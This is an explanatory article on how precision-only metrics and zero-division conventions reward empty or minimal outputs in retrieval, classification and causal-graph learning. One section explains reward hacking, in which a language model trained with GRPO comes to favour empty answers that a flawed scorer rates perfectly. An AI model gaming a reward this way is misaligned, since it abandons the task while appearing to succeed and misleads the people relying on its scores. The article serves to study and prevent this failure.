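# Degenerate solutions under precision-based rewards

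## How can an output that contains nothing score perfectly?

Precision is the share of a system's output that is correct. If a search engine returns ten documents and eight of them are on topic, its precision is 0.8. The measure applies wherever a system picks items from a larger set, such as documents, emails to mark as spam, links in a network inferred from data, or factual claims in a biography written by a language model. It accounts for wrong items the system included, but not for correct items it left out.

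A system can easily raise its precision by returning fewer items. If it returns only its highest-confidence item, its precision will usually be very high, and if it returns nothing, it makes no false positives, the only errors that precision counts. Such outputs are *degenerate solutions*, meaning that they score at or near the maximum while doing almost none of the task. Whether an empty output scores perfectly depends on how the person writing the scoring code chooses to handle it.

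### Counting right and wrong items

Suppose a library holds four documents on tidal power among several hundred on other subjects. A reader searches for tidal power, and the engine returns five documents, of which three are on the subject. Those three are true positives (TP), items that the engine returned and that are correct. The two stray documents are false positives (FP). The document on tidal power that the engine missed is a false negative (FN). Three measures follow from these counts:

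- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 3/5 = 0.60
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 3/4 = 0.75
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 6/9 ≈ 0.67

Recall is the share of the correct items that the output covers. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays close to the smaller number. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.01, the ordinary average is about 0.5 and F1 is about 0.02.

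### Zero divided by zero

If the engine returns nothing, it has no true positives and no false positives, so its precision is 0/0. This is undefined, because dividing a by b means finding the one number that gives a when multiplied by b, and every number gives 0 when multiplied by 0. The smallest non-empty outputs don't suggest a value either, since an output with one item has precision 1 if the item is right and 0 if it is wrong. Whoever writes the scorer has to choose what it returns in this case, and that choice is called the *zero-division convention*.

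Suppose a query has ten relevant documents. System A returns ten documents, eight right and two wrong. System B returns nothing. A's precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8 under any convention for scoring empty outputs. B's precision is 0/0, so its value is whatever the scorer's author chose.

If the author chose 1, B beats A. This choice is reasonable because precision is one minus the share of wrong items in the output, and B returned no wrong items. If the author chose 0, A wins, on the view that B failed to give the reader any documents. Leaving the value undefined is most faithful to the arithmetic, but then nobody can compare A with B on precision, and any average that includes the value is also undefined. Many scorers therefore drop the query from B's total and average over the remaining queries, but in this example there are none.

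Recall and F1 are both defined in this example. B's recall is 0/10, and its F1, computed from the counts, is 0/(0 + 0 + 10), so both are 0. Recall is undefined whenever no relevant document exists, whatever the system returns. F1 is undefined only when no relevant document exists and the system also returns nothing. In that case the empty output is correct, and a score of 1 seems fair. But always setting undefined precision to 1 gives an empty output the same score even when there were ten relevant documents to find.

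### Averaging per query and pooling

Scorers usually combine results from many queries. Averaging per query, also called macro-averaging, computes precision for each query and takes the mean. Pooling, or micro-averaging, adds up the true and false positives from all queries and computes precision once from the totals.

The two systems now receive a second query, also with ten relevant documents. A again returns eight right documents and two wrong ones. B, which returned nothing for the first query, now returns ten documents. The table shows B's precision over the two queries together if seven of those ten are right, and if nine are. A's precision is 0.80 throughout.

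| Treatment of B's empty answer | B, with 7 of 10 right on the second query | B, with 9 of 10 right on the second query |
|---|---|---|
| Average per query, empty counts as 1 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Average per query, empty counts as 0 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Average per query, empty left undefined | no score | no score |
| Average per query, empty skipped | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Pool all documents | 0.70 | 0.90 |

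When B gets seven documents right, averaging with empty outputs scored as 1 ranks B above A, while pooling ranks A above B. When B gets nine right, averaging with empty outputs scored as 0 ranks A higher, while pooling ranks B higher. A has found sixteen of the twenty relevant documents in both cases, compared with B's seven or nine. F1 on the pooled counts correctly ranks A higher both times, at 0.80 against 0.47 or 0.60 for B.

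Pooling weights each query by the number of documents the system returned for it. The pooled ratio is undefined only if the system returns nothing for every query, so pooling rarely needs the convention. But a query with no output has no weight, so a system can drop its hard queries without a penalty. The same is true when the scorer averages per query and skips those with no output.

### What common scorers do

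According to the documentation for *sklearn.metrics.precision_score*, the precision function in the widely used Python library scikit-learn, the user can choose what the function returns when the denominator is zero. By default, it returns 0 and raises a warning. The user can instead set the value to 1, or to "nan" (not a number), which excludes the case from the average.

A worked example in the documentation shows how much that setting can change a score. A classifier labels six items, two from each of three classes, and assigns them all to the first class. Two of the six labels are correct, so its precision on the first class is 0.33. It never predicts the other two classes, so each gets 0 by default, or 1 if the user has chosen that value. The average over the classes is 0.11 by default, 0.78 with the value at 1, and 0.33 if the function leaves the unpredicted classes out. A second classifier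 in the same documentation uses all three labels and also gets two of six right, but its average is 0.22 under every setting. The classifier that predicts only one class therefore scores lower than the second under the default and higher under both alternatives, although the two are right equally often. Pooling the predictions across classes gives both a precision of 2/6.

tidymodels (2025), a collection of packages for the R language, takes the skipping route in its yardstick package. The package treats precision as undefined for a class that the model never predicted and removes the class from the average. It does at least print a warning, with the number of true cases that the class contained.

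The standard scoring program in search research is trec_eval, which is used for the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By default, it ignores any query for which relevant documents exist but the system retrieved none. This lets researchers evaluate on part of a collection, but according to NIST's help text for version 8.1 (2006), it also means that "if a system improperly retrieves no docs, it will not be detected". The -c option makes the program count each missing query as 0, and the sample command for official use includes it. The program also reports precision after a fixed number of documents, such as ten, and counts any that the system failed to supply as non-relevant. On that measure system B scores 0/10, so no convention for empty outputs is needed.

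An evaluator that skips queries with no results can score an empty output higher than a wrong one. Lemur Project's *Incorrect MAP evaluation* (2018), a bug report on the evaluator of the Galago search toolkit, describes a test with two queries and one relevant document for each. The system finds the first document and returns nothing for the second query, yet the evaluator reports a mean average precision (a precision-based measure for ranked lists) of 1. Adding one irrelevant document to the second query's results lowers the figure to 0.5, which is the correct value for both runs. This happened because the evaluator divided by the number of queries with results instead of the number of queries in the test.

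### When silence is sometimes right

A more careful convention gives an empty output a perfect score only when there was nothing to find. TREC tried this in 2015, in a task where systems monitored a live sample of Twitter for ten days and chose tweets to send to a user's phone. They could send at most ten a day for each interest profile, a short description of a topic the user wants to follow. *Overview of the TREC-2015 Microblog Track* (Lin, Efron and colleagues, 2015) describes the main measure, which was essentially precision with partial credit, or the total credit for the returned tweets divided by the number returned. A highly relevant tweet earned 1, a relevant one 0.5, and a wrong or repetitive one 0, with deductions for delay.

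As special cases, a system that returned nothing scored 1 on a day without relevant tweets and 0 on a day with them. A system that returned anything on a day without relevant tweets scored 0.

Even under this rule, a run that never returned a tweet scored 0.2471, because 126 of the 510 combinations of profile and day had no relevant tweets. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Effects of Latency Penalties in Evaluating Push Notification Systems* that most entrants scored lower. They also noticed that several systems in the middle of the ranking had pushed hardly anything, so their scores were very close to the empty run's.

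The next year's results were similar. *Overview of the TREC 2016 Real-Time Summarization Track* (Lin, Roegiest and colleagues, 2016) lists 41 runs on a similar measure without the deduction for delay. The empty run scored 0.2339, higher than 25 of them, and the best run scored only 0.2698. The organisers also computed a variant that gives every system 0 on days with nothing relevant, and on this variant the empty run scored 0. The run that ranked first on the variant sent 2,236 notifications and had ranked 36th of 41 on the official measure. For the 2015 entrants, Tan and colleagues compared the same two ways of scoring silence and found no discernible relationship between the resulting scores.

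The official rule is defensible, because phone notifications interrupt people and a system that stays quiet when it has nothing relevant to send is useful to them. But Tan and colleagues observe that a user cannot tell whether a silent day really was empty, and so has no reason to credit the system for it. They had no user studies that could settle the question. The two campaigns do show that the treatment of empty output can decide most of a ranking, even among working systems built to find tweets.

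The 2016 campaign also used pooling. Besides the official judges, paid assessors, most of them students, rated tweets on their own phones. The organisers pooled these ratings to compute precision because some profiles received only a handful, and averaging per profile would have magnified the effect of those profiles. One run ranked fifth of 41 on this pooled precision, based on 42 rated tweets, while the official measure placed it below the empty run. The two rankings also relied on different judges, so the gap can't be attributed to pooling alone.

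### From a report to a reward

The organisers of the 2015 track had doubts about using their own scoring rule to guide system development. On a day with no relevant tweets, the score drops from 1 to 0 as soon as a system returns a single tweet, and Lin and colleagues expected such jumps to cause trouble for people tuning a system. An odd scoring convention does much more damage when people optimise for the score than when they only report it.

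A perfect score for an empty output does limited damage when it only appears in a report. A reader who sees a precision of 1 beside a count of zero documents can work out what happened, and the software may have printed a warning. Most importantly, the system was probably built to do the task, and nobody was looking for the gap in the formula.

Training removes those protections. In reinforcement learning, a program called the *policy*, here usually a language model, produces outputs. A scorer gives each output a number, called the *reward*, and a training procedure adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The procedure uses only the reward, not the purpose the reward was meant to capture, so it favors an empty answer with a reward of 1 over an answer with eight correct items and two mistakes. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward in ways that don't serve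 its purpose. It can happen without any intent by the model if the reward has a gap and training searches enough to find it.

*GRPO* (group relative policy optimisation), a common training method, has the model produce several answers to the same prompt, scores them, and compares each reward with the group's average. Answers above the average become more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose three answers have precisions of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and a fourth is empty and scores 1 by convention. The average is 0.775, so the empty answer gets by far the strongest push upward, the 0.8 answer gets a slight one, and the other two are pushed down. If the empty answer scores 0 instead, the average falls to 0.525, so all three non-empty answers are pushed up and the empty one is pushed down strongly.

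The method can only reinforce answers it samples, so the flaw has no effect until the model returns an empty answer. This offers little protection, because even if only one answer in a hundred is empty, about one in seven groups of sixteen will contain at least one empty answer.

Trainers often add a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the policy drifts from the starting model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty limits sudden changes and helps keep the model's language intact, but it has no special term for empty answers. If the starting model returns an empty answer with probability p, a policy that always does so has a divergence of ln(1/p), or about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. With a penalty weight of 0.01, this subtracts 0.046 from the reward, much less than the 0.2 difference between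 an empty answer's score of 1 and system A's score.

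## What does a precision-only reward favour in retrieval and classification?

Even if the scorer gives an empty output 0, a system can do well by returning very little. When the reward measures only precision, returning just the item the system is most sure of has an expected score at least as high as any other output, however many other good items the system has found.

### Why the safest single item wins

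Suppose a system has found six candidates, with probabilities 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 of being correct. These probabilities are *calibrated*, so that, for example, nine in ten of the items the system rates at 0.9 are correct. The expected precision of an output is the average of its items' probabilities. The best output of k items is always the k most probable ones, so the system only has to choose k.

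| k | Probability of the last item added | Expected number of correct items | Expected precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.85 | 0.925 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 2.65 | 0.883 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 3.25 | 0.813 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 3.65 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 3.85 | 0.642 |

The third candidate is correct four times out of five. Returning it raises the expected number of correct items from 1.85 to 2.65, but it lowers the expected precision from 0.925 to 0.883, so training on precision pushes the system to leave it out.

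The same thing happens with any list. Order the probabilities from highest to lowest as p₁, p₂ and so on, and write Aₖ for the average of the first k. Then:

- Aₖ₊₁ − Aₖ = (pₖ₊₁ − Aₖ) / (k + 1)
- pₖ₊₁ is no larger than any of the k probabilities that make up Aₖ, so pₖ₊₁ ≤ Aₖ and the difference is never positive.

Returning more candidates leaves their average probability unchanged only if they are all equally probable. If a search engine had a hundred documents that were certain to be relevant, it would score 1 for returning all of them and 1 for returning any one of them. It gains nothing by returning the other ninety-nine, and if one of them were even slightly doubtful, including it would lower the expected score. The zero-division convention, which gives an empty output a score c, only determines whether the system returns its safest item or nothing. Returning nothing is better whenever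 the top candidate's probability is below c.

### One sure document out of many

If a query has 200 relevant documents and the search engine returns only one of them, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.005. That is fine for someone who wants a phone number, since any correct page will do, but not for someone who needs most of the relevant documents, such as a lawyer preparing a case.

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, measured how far precision and recall can diverge in practice. They tested IBM's search system STAIRS on just under 40,000 documents for the defence in a large corporate lawsuit. The lawyers said they needed at least 75 percent of the documents relevant to each request. Paralegals ran the searches and revised them until the lawyer who had made the request confirmed in writing that the results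 were satisfactory. To estimate recall, Blair and Maron then sampled unretrieved documents from parts of the collection that seemed likely to hold relevant ones. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that they weren't search results.

Over 40 requests, precision averaged 79 percent and recall averaged 20 percent. The recall figure is an upper estimate, because the samples didn't cover the whole collection. For one request, every retrieved document was relevant, but the search found only 2.8 percent of the relevant documents. Only one request reached the lawyers' figure of 75 percent recall. It had 78.7 percent recall and 99 percent precision, so high precision doesn't always come at the expense of recall.

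Blair and Maron attribute STAIRS's low recall to the difficulty of guessing which words the relevant documents would contain. Nobody had trained the system to maximise precision, but their experiment shows how easily people accept a short, accurate output. The lawyers saw only the retrieved documents, most of which were useful, and believed that they had more than 75 percent of the relevant ones. Blair and Maron also checked whether the lawyers were mistaking precision for recall. Searches that the lawyers accepted without revision had an average precision of 85.4 percent, but the difference from the overall average was not statistically significant.

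Language models that write search queries show a similar trade-off. In a systematic review, researchers try to find every study on a question, usually with a Boolean query, which joins search terms with AND, OR and NOT. *Can ChatGPT Write a Good Boolean Query for Systematic Review Literature Search?* (2023) reports that ChatGPT's queries generally had higher precision and lower recall than those from the best automatic methods of the time. *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (2025) compares several prompts for refining such queries on 71 review topics. For one GPT-3.5 setting, switching prompts raised precision from 0.039 to 0.098 and lowered recall from 0.665 to 0.463. Reviewers would read roughly 10 documents for each relevant one instead of 25. A precision-only reward would count this as a 2.5-fold improvement, even though reviewers would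 miss another 20 percent of the relevant studies.

Precision at a fixed k doesn't have this problem. Mackey, Luo and Eban (2018), in *Constrained Classification and Ranking via Quantiles*, point out that when the size of the output is fixed, maximising precision is the same as maximising the number of correct items. With k fixed at 3, the best three of the six candidates have an expected score of 0.883, while the safest item alone has 0.95/3, or about 0.317, if the scorer counts the two missing items as wrong. Recall rises in proportion to precision, because the number of relevant documents for the query doesn't change.

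The designer still has to choose k, and no single value suits every query. At k = 10, a query with two relevant documents can't score above 0.2, while a query with 200 can score 1 with a recall of only 0.05. Moving the cut-off after training may not correct a poor choice. For linear classifiers, *Transductive Optimization of Top k Precision* (2015) argues that different values of k generally require different models.

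### Flagging only the surest case

A classifier usually has one precision score for the whole test set, so the incentive is even stronger. Instead of one sure item per query, the reward favours one sure item in the entire set. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 card payments are fraudulent, and compare three detectors:

| Detector | Payments flagged | Frauds among them | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
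| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 99.00% |
| Flags only its surest case | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 99.01% |
| Flags 200 payments | 200 | 80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 98.60% |

The third detector is the only one a bank could use. It catches 80 frauds and raises 120 false alarms, but it has lower precision than a detector that catches only one fraud.

Designers of rule-learning programs, which build classifiers out of if-then rules, ran into this problem decades ago. A simple way to choose a rule is by its precision, the share of the training examples it covers that belong to the right class. But a rule with enough conditions can cover just one example and score 100 percent, which no broader rule can beat. Such a rule will often fail on new data. A rule learner can tolerate some narrow rules, since later rules may cover the examples that earlier ones missed, but it needs protection against rules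 that fit a single example.

Fürnkranz and Flach (2005), in *ROC 'n' Rule Learning*, analysed the protections in two programs against overfitting, where a rule matches the training data but not new data. They found that CN2's significance test, which looks for rules that do better than random classification, doesn't necessarily prevent overfitting. Foil's limit on the length of a rule's encoding turned out to be largely equivalent to a variable threshold on the rule's recall.

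A very small output also makes precision hard to measure. Scott, Bellala and Willett (2009), in *The False Discovery Rate for Statistical Pattern Recognition*, derive a margin of error for a classifier's measured precision. For a single classifier chosen in advance, the margin at 95 percent confidence is √(ln 40 / 2n), where n is the number of items it flags. The margin is 0.14 for 100 flags and 0.43 for 10. For one flag it is 1.36, which is uninformative because precision lies between 0 and 1.

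The margin widens when a learner searches through many classifiers and keeps the best. With 1,000 classifiers, it is 0.23 for 100 flags and 0.73 for 10 flags. If each classifier flagged one item and had a 50% chance of being right, about 500 would have perfect precision by luck.

Scott and colleagues therefore exclude classifiers that flag too small a share of items. In their proof that the learner approaches the best possible classifier as data accumulates, the minimum share is 1/ln(n), where n is now the number of training examples. This works for the proof, but it would be a poor practical setting for a rare class. With 10,000 examples, the classifier would have to flag about 11 percent of them. If only 1 percent were positive, its precision could not exceed about 9 percent.

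### How the rare-class failure of accuracy differs

The fraud table also shows a better-known problem with accuracy, the share of all cases that a classifier labels correctly. A detector that never flags anything is 99 percent accurate because 99 percent of payments are honest, while the useful detector is only 98.6 percent accurate.

Accuracy and precision favour nearly the same output here, but for different reasons. Accuracy gives credit for each of the 9,900 honest payments that the detector leaves alone. Precision excludes both those payments and the frauds that the detector misses.

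Rebalancing the data or giving the rare class more weight can fix the problem with accuracy, but it leaves the incentive under precision in place. Suppose half of the 10,000 payments are fraudulent, and the useful detector still catches 80 percent of frauds and wrongly flags 1.2 percent of honest payments. Its accuracy is now about 89 percent, compared with 50 percent for the detector that flags nothing. But its precision is about 0.985, still below the precision of 1 for the detector that flags only one sure case.

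Accuracy improves whenever the system accepts a candidate that is more likely right than wrong, so the best choice among the six candidates is to accept the first four. Accuracy favours an empty output only if every candidate's probability of being right is below one half. A precision-only reward, by contrast, favours a single item even when the system has many strong candidates.

### Learning when only correct examples are visible

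In many applications, the training data contains no examples of wrong items. A music service has data on some of the songs a listener likes, but no list of songs they would dislike. Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Probably Approximately Precision and Recall Learning*, studied what a system can learn from such data.

In this model, each training example consists of an input, such as a listener, and one correct label drawn at random from all the correct labels for that input. The learner must produce a rule that returns a set of labels for any new input, while keeping both precision loss (one minus the expected precision) and recall loss (one minus the expected recall) low.

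A trivial rule can bring either precision loss or recall loss to zero. Cohen and colleagues assign a precision loss of zero to a rule that never returns a label, while a rule that returns every label has a recall loss of zero.

The data gives far more information about recall than about precision. If a listener likes ten songs and a rule returns four of them, the song in the training data will be among those four 40 percent of the time. The hit rate is therefore a fair estimate of recall. Estimating precision also requires the number of songs the listener likes, which the data doesn't include.

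This makes the usual approach to learning fail in the opposite direction from a precision-only reward. That approach, *empirical risk minimisation*, picks the rule with the fewest errors on the training data. The rule that returns every song never contradicts the data, so it looks perfect.

Cohen and colleagues solve this with maximum likelihood, which selects the rule that makes the observed data most probable. If a rule's set of songs were the true one, each song in it would appear in the data with probability 1/10 for a set of ten, but only 1/1,000 for a set of 1,000. The learner first discards every rule that misses an observed label. Among the rest, it picks the one with the smallest outputs, measured by the sum of the logarithms of their sizes. An empty output would be the smallest, but the learner discards it in the first step because it misses every observed label.

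Their main guarantee assumes that the true rule is among the candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ, both losses are at most ε if the number of examples is at least a constant times ln(|H|/δ)/ε, where |H| is the number of candidate rules. Since this requirement grows only logarithmically with |H|, a learner can search a very large collection of rules without needing much more data.

The guarantee is much weaker when none of the candidates is exactly right. Cohen and colleagues give an algorithm whose average of the two losses is at most five times that of the best candidate, plus a small error. They also prove that no algorithm can always get below 1.05 times the best, but whether a factor between 1.05 and five is achievable is an open question. A factor of five can be too large to guarantee anything. If the best candidate makes no mistakes but finds only half of the correct labels,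 its average loss is 0.25, and five times that is 1.25, above the maximum possible loss of 1.

In one of their negative results, the learner can be sure of zero precision loss only by returning nothing, which gives a high recall loss. Suppose each input has far more correct labels than there are training examples, and each candidate rule returns a single label. That label will almost never appear in the data, whether it is right or wrong, so the learner can't tell a perfectly precise rule from a very imprecise one. Returning nothing is a legitimate way to meet a requirement of zero errors when the data can't show which outputs are errors.

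### Reliable learning

*Reliable learning*, an older line of theory introduced by Kalai and colleagues, deals with tasks where one kind of error is much worse than the other. *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning* (Kanade and Thaler, 2014) extended it. In reliable learning, unlike the previous model, the training data includes both positive and negative examples.

A *positive reliable* classifier makes no false positives. The learner has to find a classifier that meets two conditions:

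- The probability of a false positive is at most ε.
- The probability of a false negative is at most ε above that of the best positive reliable classifier in the collection.

A classifier that never predicts the positive class meets the first condition. The second condition is meant to rule out that classifier whenever another could find a substantial share of the positive cases without any false positives.

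A second version of the theory lets the classifier answer "unknown". The learner must keep its errors below ε and must not answer "unknown" much more often than the best error-free classifier has to.

Developers can adapt ordinary classifiers to this goal. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) lists several ways, such as weighting negative examples much more heavily in training, or predicting the positive class only for the examples the classifier is most confident about.

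These conditions limit errors as a share of all cases, not as a share of the output. Suppose one case in 1,000 is positive and ε is 0.01. A classifier could flag every positive case, along with negative cases making up 1 percent of the total, and still satisfy both conditions. Its precision would be about 9 percent. A classifier that never flags anything would also satisfy them, because it misses only 0.1 percent of all cases. For the theory to be useful on a rare class, ε has to be much smaller than the share of positive cases.

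### When false positives are costly

Putting precision first makes sense in some systems. In a spam filter, to use Kanade and Thaler's example, losing an important email is a major problem and letting a spam message through is a minor nuisance. Precision also matters when someone has to investigate every flag. Scott and colleagues note that a false-positive rate of 5 percent, which may sound low, produces about 50 false alarms for every 1,000 negative cases. If the batch also contained ten real cases and the system found them all, five out of six investigations would still be wasted. Limiting the share of flags that are false guarantees that a minimum share of investigations will find a real case.

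However, harmful false positives don't justify rewarding precision alone. Suppose each correct item adds 1 to the score and each wrong item subtracts c. Returning an item that has probability p of being correct then raises the expected score if p is greater than c/(1 + c). If c is 10, the threshold is about 0.91, and only the first of the six candidates is worth returning. If c is 3, the threshold is 0.75, and the first three are worth returning.

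A high penalty for false positives can therefore make a one-item output the right answer. But if the system had a hundred candidates, each with a 0.95 probability of being correct, this calculation would favour returning all of them under either penalty, because each one adds value. Expected precision would be the same whether the system returned one or all hundred. Someone who cares about false positives usually wants the system to apply a strict standard to each item, but a precision-only reward also removes any reason to find more items that meet that standard.

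Missed cases can also do more harm than false alarms. Scott and colleagues observe that in detecting landmines or screening medical images for cancer, false alarms waste time and money, but missed cases can lead to deaths.

### What to fix alongside precision

Blair and Maron call precision "meaningless unless compared to the level of Recall desired by the user". Setting that level in advance is one way to make the objective meaningful. Scott and colleagues study a learner that maximises precision while keeping recall at or above a chosen value. They show that its precision comes close to the best possible under that condition, and that its recall falls below the chosen value by no more than a margin of error.

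The size of the recall floor matters a great deal because the system has no incentive to exceed it. Mackey and colleagues use this to simplify the problem. Since precision is "trivially maximized by predicting few or no positives", the best classifier will find only as many positives as the floor requires. With a floor of 0.8 and 100 frauds, it finds 80, and its precision is 80/(80 + FP), where FP is the number of false positives. Maximising precision then means minimising false positives. This is a sensible goal, but the classifier is not rewarded for finding the 81st fraud and can miss the 20 that are hardest to detect.

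Another option is to maximise recall while keeping precision above a set minimum. The system is then still rewarded for finding more correct items, as long as it meets that minimum. *Strong Optimal Classification Trees* (2021) includes a minimum precision as a training constraint, for uses such as product recommendations, where a bad suggestion matters more than a missed one. A third option is to fix the size of the output, as precision at k does.

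Adding a recall floor to the objective doesn't ensure that the trained system meets it. One common method adjusts a penalty during training until the system meets the floor. Mackey and colleagues warn that this gives no guarantee unless training runs until it converges, and developers of neural networks often stop earlier. Their own method sets the classifier's threshold directly from the scores of known positive examples. For a recall floor of 0.8, it sets the threshold so that 80 percent of those scores are above it.

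A recall floor is also harder to check in use than a limit on output size. Anyone can count the items a system returned, but measuring recall requires knowing which correct items it left out. The lawyers in the STAIRS experiment accepted searches that fell far short of their own floor because they could judge only the documents that had been retrieved.

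## Why does an empty graph score well in structure learning?

Structure learning means inferring from data a graph of which variables or objects are linked. As with documents, a precision-only reward favours a graph with only the surest edge. But researchers often score a graph by its distance from the true one, and an empty graph does well on that measure for a different reason.

*A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning* (Kitson, Constantinou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the task with a small model of lung cancer. The model has five variables: cancer, two causes (one of them smoking) and two effects (a cloudy X-ray and shortness of breath). It has four arrows, one from each cause to cancer and one from cancer to each effect. No arrow joins smoking to the X-ray, because smoking affects the X-ray only through cancer. Once a doctor knows whether a patient has cancer, knowing whether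 the patient smokes doesn't change the probability of a cloudy X-ray.

A structure-learning algorithm tries to recover those four arrows from patient records. It usually looks for a directed acyclic graph, in which no path of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. There are 29,281 such graphs on five variables and about 784 billion on eight, so algorithms can't check every graph in larger problems and often make mistakes.

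### Distance from the true graph

The *structural Hamming distance* (SHD) is the smallest number of edges that must be added, removed or reversed to turn the learned graph into the true one. A lower SHD is better, and only a perfect match scores 0.

Suppose an algorithm finds all four arrows in the cancer graph and adds five false ones. Correcting its graph takes five removals, so its SHD is 5. Correcting an empty graph takes four additions, so its SHD is 4. The empty graph scores better, even though it contains none of the correct arrows.

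This happens whenever a learned graph has more false edges than true ones. If the true graph has a edges, and the learned graph has TP correct edges and FP false ones, then:

- SHD of the learned graph = (a − TP) + FP
- SHD of the empty graph = a

The learned graph beats the empty one only if TP is greater than FP, so its precision must exceed one half. An arrow that joins the right variables in the wrong direction doesn't affect this comparison, because reversing it takes one change, as does adding the correct arrow to the empty graph.

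Adding an edge that has probability p of being correct lowers the expected structural Hamming distance (SHD) only if p is above one half, the same threshold that applies to accuracy in classification. If no candidate edge exceeds that threshold, the empty graph has the lowest expected SHD.

Few candidate edges reach that threshold without strong evidence, because true graphs are usually sparse. *Large-scale empirical validation of Bayesian Network structure learning algorithms with noisy data* (Constantinou, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested algorithms on six networks, each with between one and two edges per variable. The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of variables. Alarm, a network for monitoring patients, has 37 variables and 46 edges among 666 pairs, or about 7 percent. Pathfinder, a network for diagnosing diseases of the lymph nodes, has 195 edges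 among 5,886 pairs, so an algorithm that picked a pair at random would be right only about 3 percent of the time.

An SHD of 10 may be good for a graph with 100 variables and poor for one with ten, so researchers often normalise it, but they divide by different numbers. One version uses n², the number of possible directed links among n variables, including links from a variable to itself. *CausalArena* (2026), a recent benchmark, uses n(n − 1), which leaves out those self-links. Both make the empty graph's distance look tiny when the true graph is large and sparse. Kitson and colleagues mention a third version, which divides by the number of true edges. The empty graph then always scores 1, so a score below 1 means an algorithm did better than returning nothing.

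### Empty graphs that beat real algorithms

*Evaluating structure learning algorithms with a balanced scoring function* (Constantinou, 2019) describes a hypothetical graph in which only 1 percent of the pairs of variables have an edge. A measure that counts differences between graphs would rate an empty output as up to 99 percent accurate, because it is right about every pair without an edge. An ordinary graph can be this sparse. If 200 variables form a single chain, each causing the next, the chain has 199 arrows among 19,900 pairs, which is exactly 1 percent, even though it connects every variable to all the others.

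In *Efficient Causal Graph Discovery Using Large Language Models*, Jiralerspong, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared statistical algorithms with methods that ask GPT-4 which variables cause which, based on descriptions of the variables. One test used the Child network, a 20-variable, 25-arrow model of congenital heart disease in newborns. The normalised distance divides by 20², so an empty graph, which misses all 25 arrows, scores 25/400 = 0.0625. They report that this is better than the score of every method they compared.

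In the detailed results, only one method beat the empty graph. It used GPT-4 along with correlations from 10,000 data samples, and its distance was 0.055. The other 17 results range from 0.065 to 0.21. The method at 0.065 probably beat the empty graph too, since its reported precision and recall imply 21 errors, or a distance of 0.0525. Most methods still did worse than the empty graph, including some that had learned a great deal. With 10,000 samples, the GES algorithm found 21 of the 25 arrows but also returned 26 false ones, so its distance was about 0.08.

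The pattern was similar on a much larger network, which links nerve damage to symptoms and has 221 variables and 770 arrows. An empty graph scores 770/221², or about 0.0158. Only the GPT-4 method did better, at 0.014. It found a quarter of the arrows and was the only method with precision above one half.

Constantinou, Kitson and colleagues (2023), in *Open problems in causal structure learning*, found the same problem in a study of COVID-19 in the UK. Their data covered 17 variables, such as infections, hospital admissions and lockdowns, over 866 days. The graphs that algorithms learned from these data had SHDs of 30 to 90 when compared with a 37-edge graph built from human knowledge. An empty graph would have scored 37, better than most of the learned graphs, even though it implies that infections don't affect hospital admissions.

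The researchers also combined the learned graphs into seven averages, each covering one type of algorithm or data. Four of the averages had an SHD below 37, and the lowest was 32.5. SHD and F1 ranked some of these graphs very differently. The average for data that mixed numbers and categories had the worst SHD of the seven, at 59, but the second-best F1, at 0.385.

In the COVID-19 result, the algorithms scored worse than the empty graph mainly because so many of their edges were absent from the reference graph. Sparsity can't fully explain the result, because the reference has edges between 27 percent of the pairs. Some of the disagreement could also come from mistakes in the reference, since nobody knows the true causal graph of the pandemic.

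*ACCESS* (2025), a benchmark of causal links between events, reports similar behaviour. Its true graphs are sparse, but the algorithms predicted many edges, most of them wrong, so their SHDs were much higher than the size of the graphs. If size here means the number of edges, an empty graph would have had a lower SHD.

### How the metrics rank bad graphs

SHD is only one of the measures in use. Constantinou reviewed how 137 papers evaluated their algorithms and found that 29 reported SHD, 47 reported some other count of differences between graphs, and 12 reported precision and recall. Half of the papers used only one kind of evaluation.

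He then compared the measures on hypothetical graphs, all scored against the same true graph. The true graph has ten variables and ten arrows, so 35 of the 45 pairs have no edge. The table gives seven of his examples.

| Learned graph | Correct edges | False edges | Precision | Recall | F1 | SHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Partly correct | 7 | 5 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 8 |
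| Half right | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 | undefined | 10 |
| Every true edge and 20 false ones | 10 | 20 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 | 20 |
| Fully connected | 10 | 35 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.36 | 35 |
| Most inaccurate | 0 | 35 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 45 |

The fully connected graph has an edge between every pair of nodes, and in this version all ten true edges point the right way. The most inaccurate graph has an edge between every pair of nodes that is unconnected in the true graph, and no other edges.

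SHD scores the two extremes correctly, but it gives the empty graph the same score as a graph with half of the true edges and ranks it far above one with all of them. Constantinou objects that an empty graph is useless in practice. In a Bayesian network, which attaches probabilities to the graph, information about one variable changes the estimates for others only if edges connect them. Some algorithms rule out empty graphs by requiring the graph to be connected.

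F1 is undefined for the empty graph because Constantinou computes it from precision and recall instead of from the counts, but he plots it as 0.

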